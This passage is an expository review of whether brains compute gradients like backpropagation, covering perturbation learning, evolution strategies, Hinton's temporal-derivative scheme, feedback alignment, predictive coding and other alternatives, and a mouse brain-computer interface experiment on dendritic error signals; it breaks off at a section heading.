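Results from networks with several layers still fit the general pattern. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites a finding that ordinary node perturbation needs 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation. The paper's improved version, which also removes correlations between a layer's inputs, learns far faster and comes close to backpropagation on some tasks.

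### Hinton's inference from evolution

Hinton knew that "some very good researchers" had proposed that the brain learns by random perturbation. In his slides he replied, "Do you really believe that evolution could not find an efficient way" to make a feature more useful to the higher-level features that depend on it? He added "have faith!" in brackets.

The scaling results support the first half of this argument. Perturbation alone is too slow to train all of a brain's synapses from scratch, so an animal with a better method would have a large advantage. That doesn't show that evolution produced one. Wheels are efficient, for example, but no animal has them, because natural selection can reach a design only through intermediate stages that are themselves useful. Hinton's question also depends on the assumption that animals have to adapt features deep in a sensory pathway to the features above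 them. If inherited wiring and simpler learning rules are good enough, a better method would give an animal less of an advantage.

Even if the inference is right, it supports only the middle version of the shared principle, since "an efficient way" need not be backpropagation. The same slides list three "obvious reasons" why the brain cannot be doing backpropagation, which Hinton then tries to get around. He later told Ford that there were some reasons to believe the brain might not use it, and that whatever the brain used instead would be interesting to try in machines. In slides for a 2017 Stanford course, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone wrote that we have no idea whether the brain can do backpropagation, but no reason to think that it can't.

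The inference is also weaker for small circuits. For example, theorists have used perturbation to model how birds learn to sing. A bird can vary its song and judge whether it improved, and the number of trials stays manageable because there are few outputs to adjust.

### How accurate the direction has to be

An inexact gradient can still reduce the error, which helps Hinton's argument because biology is noisy. A small enough step lowers the error whenever it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. In the two-unit chain, if the first weight received the output's error of −1 without the multiplication by the second weight, its gradient would appear to be −1 instead of −2. The size would be wrong, but the weight would still rise, as it should. This shortcut fails if the second weight is negative. Multiplying by only the sign of the second weight would give the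 right direction in every case.

However, a learning rule whose steps are only slightly better than chance learns slowly. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a step and the steepest way down, so c is 1 for a perfect step and 0 for one at right angles. If the error surface curves equally in every direction, the best step along the imperfect direction reduces the error c² times as much as the best step along the steepest one. A rule whose steps are 84 degrees off has a c of about 0.1, so it needs roughly 100 times as many steps as gradient descent. At a given angle, this slowdown is the same for 10¹⁴ synapses as for 1,000.

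For a single random nudge, by contrast, the average value of c² is 1 divided by the number of weights, so its direction gets worse as the network grows. This is the scaling result again. A large brain therefore needs an error signal that stays roughly right for each neuron as the number of neurons increases, though the signal can be quite inaccurate. Hinton similarly says in his slides that gradient descent works very well with added noise as long as the noise doesn't consistently push in the wrong direction.

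### Learning without a long chain of credit

Another possibility is that the brain doesn't send credit through many layers. Hinton's slides begin with a way to do most of the learning without doing so. A first layer of features learns to reconstruct the pixels of an image, a second layer learns to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. Each layer has its own objective and uses no labels. Backpropagation runs through the whole stack only at the end, to adjust it to a task. This method beat ordinary backpropagation on handwritten digits in 2006, and a similar system set a record for recognising speech in 2009. According to Hinton, most of the information in the final weights comes from the structure of the inputs, and the labels modify the features only slightly.

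On this account, a brain could learn most things without deep credit assignment. It would still need to assign credit within each pair of layers, because the units that encode an image and the connections that reconstruct it have to improve together. The slides describe this problem and a possible local rule for solving it. Engineers have also largely abandoned layer-by-layer training because training all the layers together usually works better. Features that are good for reconstructing an image aren't necessarily useful for a particular task.

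Marblestone proposed a more flexible arrangement, in which the brain has many objectives, each for a particular area and stage of development. Detecting simple motion might provide the training signal for recognising hands, and hands and faces together might provide the signal for recognising where somebody is looking. Genes would specify the order of training, and each area would need to assign credit only over a short distance. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022), which Hinton co-wrote, explored a machine version of this. It gave parts of the network their own objectives, and found that perturbing activities gave less noisy gradient estimates than perturbing weights.

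A recent experiment shows the benefit of dividing up the problem. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, trained language models with 8.44 million weights almost entirely by perturbation. One model was a single network, and another was a pair of smaller networks that learned from different kinds of text. Each network in the pair had its own error, so nudging the weights in one added no noise to the other's error. The models were scored by the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using their predictions, with lower scores being better. With about the same amount of computing, the pair reached 2.5 bits, while single networks reached 2.9 to 3.0.

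Splitting the model into halves kept them from developing shared features. Dividing it into 256 parts made the gradient estimates much more accurate still, but used computing time less efficiently. Local objectives therefore reduce the amount of credit assignment a brain has to do, but a brain made entirely of separate learners couldn't build one ability on another.

### Tuning billions of weights by random changes

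Since 2023, perturbation has had some successes that the scaling results seemed to rule out. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) used it for fine-tuning, which means further training a network that has already learned from a great deal of data. It worked, although theory predicted that it would be catastrophically slow for large models. Perturbation also uses less memory than backpropagation because it needs no backward pass. With a single graphics processor, they could train a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion using backpropagation.

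*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) took weight perturbation further with a family of methods called evolution strategies. Each round makes copies of a model, adds different random noise to all the weights in each copy, scores the copies on a task, and shifts the original weights towards the noise that scored well. The task was to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (100 × (6 + 3) + 50). With only 30 copies per round, a model with 3 billion weights improved from 10.0% to 60.5% correct. The best result from reinforcement learning, which uses backpropagation to adjust the weights after each reward, was 32.5%.

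Thirty trials can be enough for billions of weights, even though they give a very noisy estimate of the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive a formula for the noise. For one block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, 30 random directions would give an estimate whose error is about 750 times as large as the gradient. Most of that noise must therefore be nearly harmless, and several studies suggest why. Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models*, found that the gradient is concentrated in a few directions during fine-tuning. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that good solutions to many tasks lie densely around the weights of a trained model. Fine-tuning is thus close to the favourable case that Werfel and colleagues described, a problem with far fewer dimensions than weights.

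The noise can still do some harm. *Hyper-ES* (2026) shows that the useless parts of the updates can add up over many rounds and move a model away from its original weights.

Allaire and Le Digabel's group found, however, that the gradient is spread over many directions when a network learns from scratch. Their method worked better than earlier ones of its kind but still trained the language model GPT-2 Small less well than backpropagation did. In the earlier experiment with 20 million weights, training with one random direction per step failed completely. Twenty directions brought the loss to 8.17, close to the 8.02 that gradient descent reached, but took 30 hours instead of 2.5. Both models had barely learned anything, since a loss of 8.02 means the model typically gave the right next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

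In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with a population of 1,048,576. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but training took about 180 times as many processor-hours. The two models also had different designs, so the learning method may not explain the whole difference in their scores. With a population of two, the method did much worse. Using the same method to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%.

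Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the network grows. Evolution strategies are therefore a slow way of following a gradient. A brain that learned this way would fit the middle version but contradict the strong one.

Random changes and a broadcast reward might be enough to adapt a newborn's brain if it resembles a network that has already had some training. But the language models in these experiments got their useful features from backpropagation over enormous amounts of text, whereas a newborn gets its features from wiring rules that fit in a genome. Qiu's group could also test 30 versions of a model in each round and restore the original weights after every test. An animal has one brain and can't undo one attempt before making the next. Random perturbation is most believable as a way to adjust skills that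 use features the brain already has, while Hinton's argument is strongest for learning the features themselves.

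## How a brain might compute a gradient

Backpropagation gives each unit in an artificial network its own error signal, and a large brain that follows a gradient would need something similar. Three years after the 1986 paper on the algorithm, Francis Crick (1989), a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had turned to neuroscience, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". O'Reilly (2026) says in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that many scientists have believed ever since that backpropagation is incompatible with the biology of the brain.

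One of Crick's points, according to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019), was that backpropagation seems to need errors to travel rapidly back along axons from the synapses at their far ends. Spikes normally travel the other way. Stephen Grossberg had raised a related problem, that a neuron could calculate its own error only if it knew the strengths of all the synapses downstream of it.

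### Four objections

Hinton's 2014 slides on backpropagation in the brain listed three objections, and in a 2016 talk at Stanford he added a fourth, that nobody gives the brain the right answers. Backpropagation compares an output with a target, but most of what a child sees comes without a label.

His answer was that the input can provide the target. A network can try to reconstruct its own input, or predict one part of a picture from the parts around it. Class Central's *Stanford Seminar*, a list of the talk's headings, also mentions the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, in which upward connections that interpret an image and downward connections that generate one take turns training each other. Lillicrap and colleagues add that input from one sense can be used to predict input from another, and present input to predict future input, in which case the target arrives a moment later. Language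 models have since made this answer very convincing, because they learn most of what they know by predicting the next piece of text. It shows that a brain could have targets without a teacher, but it doesn't show which targets the brain uses.

Another objection was that neurons send spikes rather than numbers. Hinton treated spikes as random events whose average rate represents the number. A gradient calculated from spikes is then noisy but correct on average, and gradient descent tolerates this kind of noise.

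The remaining two objections are harder to answer. In backpropagation, units send activity forwards and errors backwards, but a neuron has only one kind of output. If it fires 20 times a second, the cells that receive its spikes have no obvious way to distinguish a rate that represents a feature of the picture from one that represents an error. An error can also be negative, unlike a firing rate.

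Backpropagation also multiplies each error by the same weight that carried the activity forwards. If the synapse from one neuron to another has a strength of 0.7, a synapse going back must have the same strength. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that two-way connections are much more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but that many pairs of neurons lack them. Even where both connections exist, something has to make their strengths match.

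In 2014 Hinton suggested that exact matching was unnecessary. Many neurons in the same layer respond to similar things, so if a return connection is missing, connections from similar neurons could learn to compensate. He presented this idea tentatively, labelling that part of his slides "this is where the woffle starts". By 2016 he had a better answer, that random return connections can work.

### Error as a change in activity

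Hinton (2007) addressed the problem of the two signals in *How are error derivatives represented in the brain*, which promised "a simple way" for a neuron to represent a feature and an error at the same time. The neuron's activity represents the feature, and the rate at which that activity changes represents the error.

Take an output unit that uses the logistic function and gives a probability of p = 0.6 that a picture shows a cat. It does show a cat, so the target is d = 1. The usual error measure for probabilities is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the target is 1. Two slopes give the effect of the unit's total input, x, on this error:

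- slope of the error for p: −1/p = −1.67
- slope of p for x: p(1 − p) = 0.24

Multiplying them gives −0.4, which is p − d. The same formula holds when the target is 0.

Now let the output drift from the prediction towards the target:

y(t) = p + t(d − p)

The output starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.64 at t = 0.1 and 0.8 at t = 0.5. Its rate of change is d − p = 0.4 throughout, which is the negative of the error's slope. If the output had been too high, it would have fallen, so a rate of change can represent a negative error even though the activity is always positive.

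The drift then has to reach the layers below. Suppose that a hidden unit with an activity of 0.5 feeds the cat unit with a weight of 2 and a dog unit with a weight of 1. The dog unit's output was 0.3 and should have been 0, so it drifts at −0.3. Both units send feedback to the hidden unit through return connections of the same strengths. The feedback therefore changes at a rate of:

2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.5

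A logistic unit with an activity of 0.5 has a slope of 0.25, so the hidden unit's activity rises at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Backpropagation gives the same number, because it combines the same errors, weights and slope. If the weight to the cat unit were −2, the hidden unit's activity would fall at 0.275 instead. In the two-unit chain, the right change for the first weight depended on the sign of the second weight. Here feedback carries that information, so no neuron needs direct access to another's synapses. The process can repeat through any number of layers, provided the drift is small.

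Each synapse can then follow a simple rule:

change in synaptic strength = small constant × presynaptic activity × rate of change of postsynaptic activity

"Presynaptic" refers to the sending cell and "postsynaptic" to the receiving one. If a cell with an activity of 0.8 feeds the hidden unit, its synapse changes by 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 times the constant. The rule resembles Hebb's, except that the synapse changes only when the receiving cell's activity is changing, so it stays the same if both cells fire fast but steadily.

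With real spikes, the synapse has to compare the receiving cell's firing rate just after an incoming spike with its rate just before. A synapse does roughly this if it strengthens when the receiving cell fires after the incoming spike and weakens when the cell fires beforehand. Experimenters had found such timing effects but had no good explanation of their purpose. Hinton wrote on one of his slides, "You need a computational theory to recognize what you discovered!" O'Reilly supports the general scheme but thinks the simple timing rule breaks down when neurons fire in more realistic patterns. He suggests that the synapse instead keeps a fast and a slow running average of its activity. The fast average is above the slow one when activity is rising and below it when activity is falling.

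### What the scheme asks of a brain

In the example, the hidden unit's activity changed only because of the errors above it, which requires that feedback would otherwise have left the activity at 0.5. The connections must therefore already reconstruct each layer from the one above, which is why Hinton's slides started with layers trained to do that. If the reconstruction is poor, the activity shifts as soon as feedback arrives, and synapses will change as if this shift were an error.

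The scheme also uses a neuron's rate of change to represent error, so that rate can't also represent how fast something in the world is changing. When a bird flies across the scene, neurons that represent its position change their activity for reasons unrelated to any mistake. According to a listener's notes on the 2016 talk, *Stanford Colloquium on Computer Systems*, Hinton's solution was that if the brain needs to know how fast something is changing, other neurons must represent that. But the position neurons' own activity would still change, so their synapses would have to learn only in the brief period when the change means an error. Whittington and Bogacz similarly criticize a model based on the same principle for needing a control signal to show when the target is present.

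Hinton also derived a prediction that return connections should follow the reverse rule, changing in proportion to the presynaptic cell's rate of change multiplied by the postsynaptic cell's activity. For the hidden unit and the cat unit, the upward connection changes in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The cat unit is the presynaptic cell for the downward connection, so the product is 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. The two connections therefore stay equal if they start equal, and otherwise the difference between them stays the same unless both also decay a little. If each loses 1% of its strength at every step, less than 1% of the original difference is left after 500 steps.

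### From Boltzmann machines to the 2020 review

The idea of learning from a difference between two states goes back to the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton worked on in the early 1980s. Its units are either on or off, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. The network's energy is minus the sum of the weights between all pairs of units that are on. Units switch at random, with a bias toward states with lower energy. If the weights from a unit's active neighbours add up to 1.2, the odds that it turns on are e^1.2 to 1, or a probability of about 77%.

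Training has two phases. In one, the visible units hold a training image while the hidden units keep switching. In the other, all the units run freely. Each connection needs to know only how often the two units it joins are on together:

change in weight = small constant × (share of time both are on with an image − share of time both are on when running freely)

If a pair is on together 70% of the time with images and 50% of the time without, its weight rises in proportion to 0.2. The phase with images applies Hebb's rule, and the phase without them applies it in reverse, which unlearns whatever the network produces by itself. On average, the weight changes follow the gradient of how probable the network makes the training images, without any error signal passing backwards. In the abstract of a talk, *Colloquium*, Hinton (2025) calls this a proof of principle that networks with hidden units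 could learn from locally available information, contrary to what most people believed at the time. He adds that "for a while" it seemed a lot more plausible than backpropagation as a model of how the brain gets its gradients. The main drawback is that the network has to run for a long time in each phase before the averages settle.

Hinton and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Representation by Recirculation*, replaced the long phases with two trips around a loop. Activity passes from a visible group of units to a hidden group and back, which reconstructs the original activity. The second trip starts from the average of the original and the reconstruction. If a visible unit's activity was 1 and its reconstruction is 0.6, it starts the second trip at 0.8. Each weight changes by the presynaptic activity times the difference in postsynaptic activity between the two trips. This is the temporal-derivative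 rule applied to two moments instead of a continuous drift. In certain restricted cases, it performs gradient descent on the reconstruction error.

In 1996, Randall O'Reilly extended recirculation to networks that produce an output from an input, with one phase for the prediction and another for the outcome. Hinton took a different approach in 2002, when he published contrastive divergence, a shortcut for training a simple kind of Boltzmann machine. It compares the data with a single reconstruction instead of waiting for the network to settle. His 2014 slides show that, when the reconstruction is close to the data, this shortcut is almost the same as training the network to reconstruct its input by backpropagation. This matters because his scheme needs layers that can reconstruct one another, and the same kind of learning can produce them.

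In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues proposed more generally, in *Backpropagation and the brain*, that feedback connections change neurons' activity and that the brain uses the resulting differences as its error signals. The differences could be between two moments or between two parts of the same cell. Because this hypothesis doesn't depend on one mechanism, it is easier to believe than Hinton's original, but it is also harder to refute, since evidence against any one mechanism doesn't rule out the others.

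When a network processes a sequence, such as a sentence of 20 words, backpropagation through time has to store every unit's activity at all 20 steps and then go back through them in reverse order. Lillicrap and colleagues find it much harder to see how the cortex could do this, and they admit that this is a large gap. They suspect that the cortex uses approximations, such as Hinton's fast weights or eligibility traces, which are temporary records at each synapse of recent activity on both sides. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes e-prop, which combines such traces with an error signal for each neuron. Networks trained with e-prop learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, but not quite as well as networks trained by backpropagation through time.

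### O'Reilly's circuit for predictions and outcomes

Hinton doesn't explain in his slides where in the brain the target comes from or what makes the output drift towards it. O'Reilly proposes a specific circuit. The pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, receives many fairly weak inputs from higher areas of the cortex, which together produce a prediction. It also receives a few unusually strong inputs from lower areas. These come in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and briefly make the pulvinar's activity reflect what actually happened. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the cortex throughout, so the cortex gets the prediction and then the outcome, and neurons across the network shift from one to the other. A complete cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

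This arrangement would provide both a teaching signal and a schedule for learning. O'Reilly argues that his is the only current theory that works at all three of Marr's levels, a claim he calls "deliberately provocative". At the top level, he argues that backpropagation drives every powerful modern network and that nothing else comes close. That is evidence for backpropagation, but his circuit only approximates it. His networks of spiking units have learned many tasks chosen because they interest psychologists, but these are far smaller than the tasks that made backpropagation's reputation. An approximation that works well in a small network can work poorly in a large one, as happened with random feedback.

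### Random feedback weights

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, kept the backward pass but did not require its weights to match the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, multiplies errors by fixed random numbers instead. A network can still learn this way, even though a random number often has the wrong sign.

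The chain of two linear units shows why learning with a fixed feedback weight can work. The input is 1, the target is 2, and the first and second weights start at 0.5 and −0.5. The feedback weight is fixed at +1, so its sign is opposite to that of the second weight. Each update is scaled by 0.1.

| Step | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
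| 2 | 0.95 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 1.17 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

At first the feedback's wrong sign makes the output slightly worse. But the second weight learns from the correct error, and because the first unit's activity is positive and growing, the second weight rises until it is positive too. From then on the feedback has the right sign, because the forward weights have adapted to it.

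*Backpropagation everywhere*, a blog post about the 2016 talk and related papers, says the method still worked when half the forward connections and half the feedback connections were missing. This makes it more plausible that a brain with incomplete two-way wiring could use it. The post also describes a study by Liao, Leibo and Poggio in which the feedback weights matched the forward weights only in sign. With some adjustments to the training procedure, this did as well as ordinary gradient descent or better. It was also more robust than random feedback, but something would still have to give the feedback connections the right signs.

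### Errors in separate neurons, and activity that changes first

In predictive coding, separate neurons carry the errors. Each ordinary unit, called a value node, has an error node that compares the unit's activity with the previous layer's prediction. When a target fixes the output, the activities shift until the influences on each value node balance, and then the weights change by a Hebbian rule.

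Take the two-unit chain with its original weights of 0.5 and 2, an input of 1 and a target of 2. Backpropagation gives an error of 1 at the output and 2 at the hidden unit (both counted as target minus output, so positive means "too low"). In a predictive coding network, the hidden unit starts at 0.5 and rises until its own error is twice the output's error. This happens at an activity of 0.9:

- hidden error: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4
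- output error: 2 − (2 × 0.9) = 0.2

The errors have the same ratio as in backpropagation, though both are smaller because the hidden unit has already moved most of the way towards a useful value. Whittington and Bogacz stress that the network needs no signal to control when it learns, because without a target the error nodes fall to zero and the weights stop changing.

The drawback is a more complicated circuit, in which each value node needs its own error node. Cortical wiring looks more diffuse than that, and O'Reilly doubts that such densely connected tissue could keep the two kinds of signal separate. But *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* argues that some cells in the upper layers of the cortex are error neurons, since researchers have recorded responses to mismatches in several species.

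Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that the movement from 0.5 to 0.9 is an advantage in its own right. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result. In their theory, called prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern that the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an ear injury keeps it from hearing the water, but it can still smell the salmon. Backpropagation would correct the expectation of sound but also weaken the expectation of smell, because both depend on the same hidden units. In prospective configuration, the hidden activity falls before the weights change. This creates an error for smell as well, so the connections to smell strengthen to compensate.

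If this is how brains learn, the strong version of the shared principle is wrong. The brain would still use a signal for each neuron to reduce an error, but it would change the connections between neurons differently than backpropagation would, and sometimes better.

### Nudges, dendrites and two forward passes

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, is closely related to the Boltzmann machine. The network first settles freely. Then a weak force nudges the output towards the target and the network settles again. For each connection, the learning rule multiplies the activities of the two units it joins, once in each settled state, and divides the change in this product by the strength of the nudge. If the product rises from 0.30 to 0.32 under a nudge of 0.1, the weight rises in proportion to 0.2. As the nudge becomes very small, the weight changes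 approach those the true gradient would give.

A brain would need to track which phase it is in, because connections have to change in one direction after the nudge and in the opposite direction without it. Whittington and Bogacz suggest that the rhythms of brain activity might do this for two-phase learning rules of this kind. Settling twice for each example is also slow, and the standard version needs the connections between two neurons to be equally strong both ways.

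A neuron with separate compartments could learn without separate phases. In a 2018 model by João Sacramento and colleagues, a pyramidal neuron receives signals from lower areas near its cell body and feedback from higher areas on its distant upper dendrite. Nearby inhibitory cells learn to predict the feedback and cancel it. When a target changes activity in the higher areas, the prediction no longer matches the feedback, and the voltage left over in the dendrite is the neuron's error. The cell can therefore hold its activity and its error at the same time. The model fits well with the complexity of real dendrites, but the leftover voltage is a reliable error signal only after the inhibitory cells have learned to predict the feedback accurately.

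Hinton's own proposal from 2022, the forward-forward algorithm, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network processes a real example in one pass and a false one, such as a picture with the wrong label, in the other. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its own "goodness" for real examples and lower it for false ones. Goodness can be the sum of the layer's squared activities, so a layer with activities of 1, 0 and 2 would have a goodness of 5. Each layer's adjustments don't depend on the layers above it, so the method needs neither return connections nor a memory of the forward pass.

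Because each layer learns independently, the basic forward-forward algorithm cannot make a feature more useful to the features above it. Hinton had earlier expected evolution to find a way to do this.

### How well the alternatives scale

Researchers usually test these methods by how well networks trained with them classify pictures. The MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, respectively, and ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Most methods do well on MNIST, so a high score there does little to distinguish one from another.

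Sergey Bartunov, Hinton, Lillicrap and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation on ImageNet in 2018. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Target propagation, which sends each layer a desired activity instead of an error, also failed, though both methods had worked on smaller images. For a while this seemed like good evidence that backpropagation needs its exact return weights.

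Results improved when researchers let the return weights learn. Kolen–Pollack learning gives the forward and return connections the same changes and lets both decay, so their weights converge. This is close to what Hinton predicted for return synapses, with decay added. Weight Mirror also adjusts the return weights to match the forward ones. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network had an error rate of 22.9% with backpropagation, 23.4% with Weight Mirror and 23.9% with Kolen–Pollack. In 2024, Product Feedback Alignment, which doesn't require the weights to match explicitly, reached 69.3% accuracy with an 18-layer network, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation.

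Machine experiments have therefore weakened the objection about mirrored connections more than the other three. A network can start without matching return connections and learn them by simple rules. These methods still send errors back as a separate kind of signal, though, so they don't address how one neuron could carry both errors and ordinary activity.

The table shows the most demanding results for each approach. They come from Al Mubasher and Awad's August 2026 survey, except for temporal derivatives, where the tasks are O'Reilly's.

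| Approach | What the brain would need | Hardest task learned |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal derivatives | Feedback that reproduces lower activity, and a signal for when to learn | A range of cognitive tasks in spiking networks |
| Fixed random feedback | A separate route for errors back to each neuron | ImageNet, far below backpropagation |
| Learned feedback | The same route, with return synapses that adapt | ImageNet, within about one percentage point |
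| Predictive coding | An error neuron for each ordinary one, and time to settle | Reduced ImageNet pictures with about 15 layers, approaching backpropagation |
| Prospective configuration | Activity that settles before synapses change | Similar to predictive coding, which is one way to produce it |
| Equilibrium propagation | Matching two-way connections and two phases | ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels |
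| Errors in dendrites | Compartments that keep feedback apart from other input | CIFAR-100 and small parts of ImageNet |
| Forward-forward | Real and false examples in separate passes | ImageNet, 26% correct against 76% for backpropagation |

Deep networks have been particularly hard to train with predictive coding. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) found a way to scale the weights and activities that let them reliably train networks of up to 128 layers with little tuning. This removes an obstacle, but their tasks were simple classification problems, so the result doesn't show that predictive coding can match backpropagation on harder ones. The amount of computation is another problem. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a version of predictive coding that performs as well as backpropagation on small photographs but uses about 100 times as much computation.

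Other recent work tries to meet several objections at once. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) presents a method for spiking networks that satisfies five criteria of biological plausibility and reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation on image datasets up to CIFAR-100. But the convolutional networks trained with backpropagation for comparison got only 58% of the CIFAR-100 images right, which is a weak baseline and so easier to match.

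In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) added the constraint that each unit must either excite or inhibit all its targets, as most neurons do. Their error signal is very crude, since with ten categories, each hidden unit receives the error for just one, regardless of its connections to the output. The network classified 96.7% of MNIST digits correctly but only 61.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 97.6% and 69.1% for a random-feedback method without the constraint. They describe the CIFAR-10 result as far from competitive. The same kind of learning beat backpropagation in a simulated running task (5,494 to 3,520) but did worse on Craftax, an open-ended exploration game (20.9 to 27.0). A rough error signal may be enough to tune movements with few outputs, where random perturbation also did best.

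Al Mubasher and Awad distinguish methods that send some form of error back through the network from those that learn only from activity at each synapse. Only methods in the first group have come close to backpropagation on full-size ImageNet. No method in the second group has matched backpropagation there or in training a large language model, and Al Mubasher and Awad say they would revise their conclusion if one did. This favours the middle version of the shared principle over the weak version alone, since the methods that do best on hard tasks stay close to the gradient.

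Some of the gap may be due more to chips than to learning rules. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is most of what backpropagation requires, but much worse at letting many units settle at their own pace. Neurons settle anyway, so a method that takes 100 times as long on a graphics processor might take a brain very little extra time. Slow hardware limits the size of the experiments researchers can run, but it doesn't explain why forward-forward learning's accuracy was 50 percentage points lower when trained on ImageNet.

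## What experiments on living neurons have found

Simulations can show which learning methods would work in a large network, but testing whether a brain uses one of them requires recordings from living neurons. The middle version of the shared principle, that the brain's changes roughly follow a gradient, predicts that teaching signals differ from one neuron to the next, that they push each neuron in the direction that improves performance, and that an animal deprived of them stops learning. The strong version, that the brain gets its gradient by something close to backpropagation, also predicts that the signals travel back through several stages and depend at each stage on the connections to the next.

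These predictions were very hard to test because nobody knew which way an individual neuron ought to change. Valerio Francioni, first author of the main experiment so far, gave MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences the example of someone learning the piano. He could record changes in the learner's brain, but he wouldn't know which neurons to adjust to improve the playing, so he couldn't recognise a signal that pointed in the right direction.

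### Mice in control of a few neurons

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing the objective themselves. They linked a few neurons in a mouse's brain to a display and rewarded the mouse when the display reached a target. Nature published the study in February 2026, but the figures here come from the January 2025 preprint.

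The neurons were large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. They contained a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell spikes, so the experimenters could follow their activity with a microscope. In each mouse they picked eight or ten cells and divided them at random into equal "plus" and "minus" groups. A striped pattern on a screen turned towards horizontal when the plus neurons were more active and towards vertical when the minus neurons were. The mouse had 28 seconds to bring the pattern to horizontal and earn a drop of sugar water. The experimenters set the threshold for success so that a mouse's ordinary brain activity would reach it about half the time.

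Six mice trained for 14 days. They succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. The minus neurons became less active while the plus neurons stayed about as active as before. This was enough to succeed because only the difference in activity between the two groups counted. The groups were intermingled in the same patch of tissue, so a mouse couldn't solve the task by raising or lowering activity across the whole patch.

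### Opposite signals in the dendrites

Francioni and colleagues looked for error signals in the upper dendrites, where they occur in Sacramento's model. A neuron's dendrites and cell body are usually active at the same time, so the experimenters compared the sizes of the two signals. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the dendritic signal from the signal near the cell body, then studied the difference between the actual and predicted dendritic signals. If the line predicted 10 and the actual signal was 12, the difference would be +2.

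The leftovers contained some information. In about a fifth of the neurons, the activity of surrounding cells during the previous two seconds predicted whether the leftover would be positive or negative with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The combined leftovers of many neurons also gave some indication of whether a trial was about to succeed (57% accuracy) and whether it had just succeeded (63%).

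The most important result is the difference between the groups. The table gives the average remaining error, measured as distance from the target, in standard deviations.

| | While the error was falling | While the error was rising |
|---|---|---|
| Plus neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Minus neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The dendrites of plus neurons were relatively stronger when things were going well, and those of minus neurons when things were going badly. A single signal broadcast to every cell would have moved both groups the same way. The gaps are only about 0.15 standard deviations, but the pattern appeared in all six mice, which would happen 1 time in 64 if each mouse's result were a coin toss. This consistency across mice is better evidence than the preprint's p-values of less than one in a million, because the comparison behind those p-values must treat the same neuron on different days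 as separate cases. It counts 292 plus neurons, but the six mice had at most 30 between them.

Mark Harnett, who led the research, calls this the "first biological evidence" of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex. By contrast, he says, with neuromodulators "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". The experiment is good evidence for the middle version's first prediction.

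It supports the second less clearly, because signals with opposite signs don't necessarily point in the right direction. The pattern turned towards the target when the plus neurons were gaining on the minus neurons, and away from it when they were losing ground. In both cases, the dendritic signals were relatively stronger in the group that was gaining. Feedback that simply boosted whichever group was gaining would produce the same pattern, and it would help the minus neurons as readily as the plus neurons. If periods of falling and rising error count equally, the two groups have almost the same average leftover, about −0.05. But the pattern persisted in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period, and the preprint reports that the signs of the signals predicted how the neurons' activity changed during learning. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals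 change synapses and how much they just shape activity from moment to moment.

The signals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling rather than how large it was, unlike the signals standard backpropagation would produce. They resemble Hinton's scheme but don't match it, because the dendrite's activity reflected the rate of change of the error, whereas in his scheme the rate of change of a neuron's activity represents the error itself.

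### Blocking the signals

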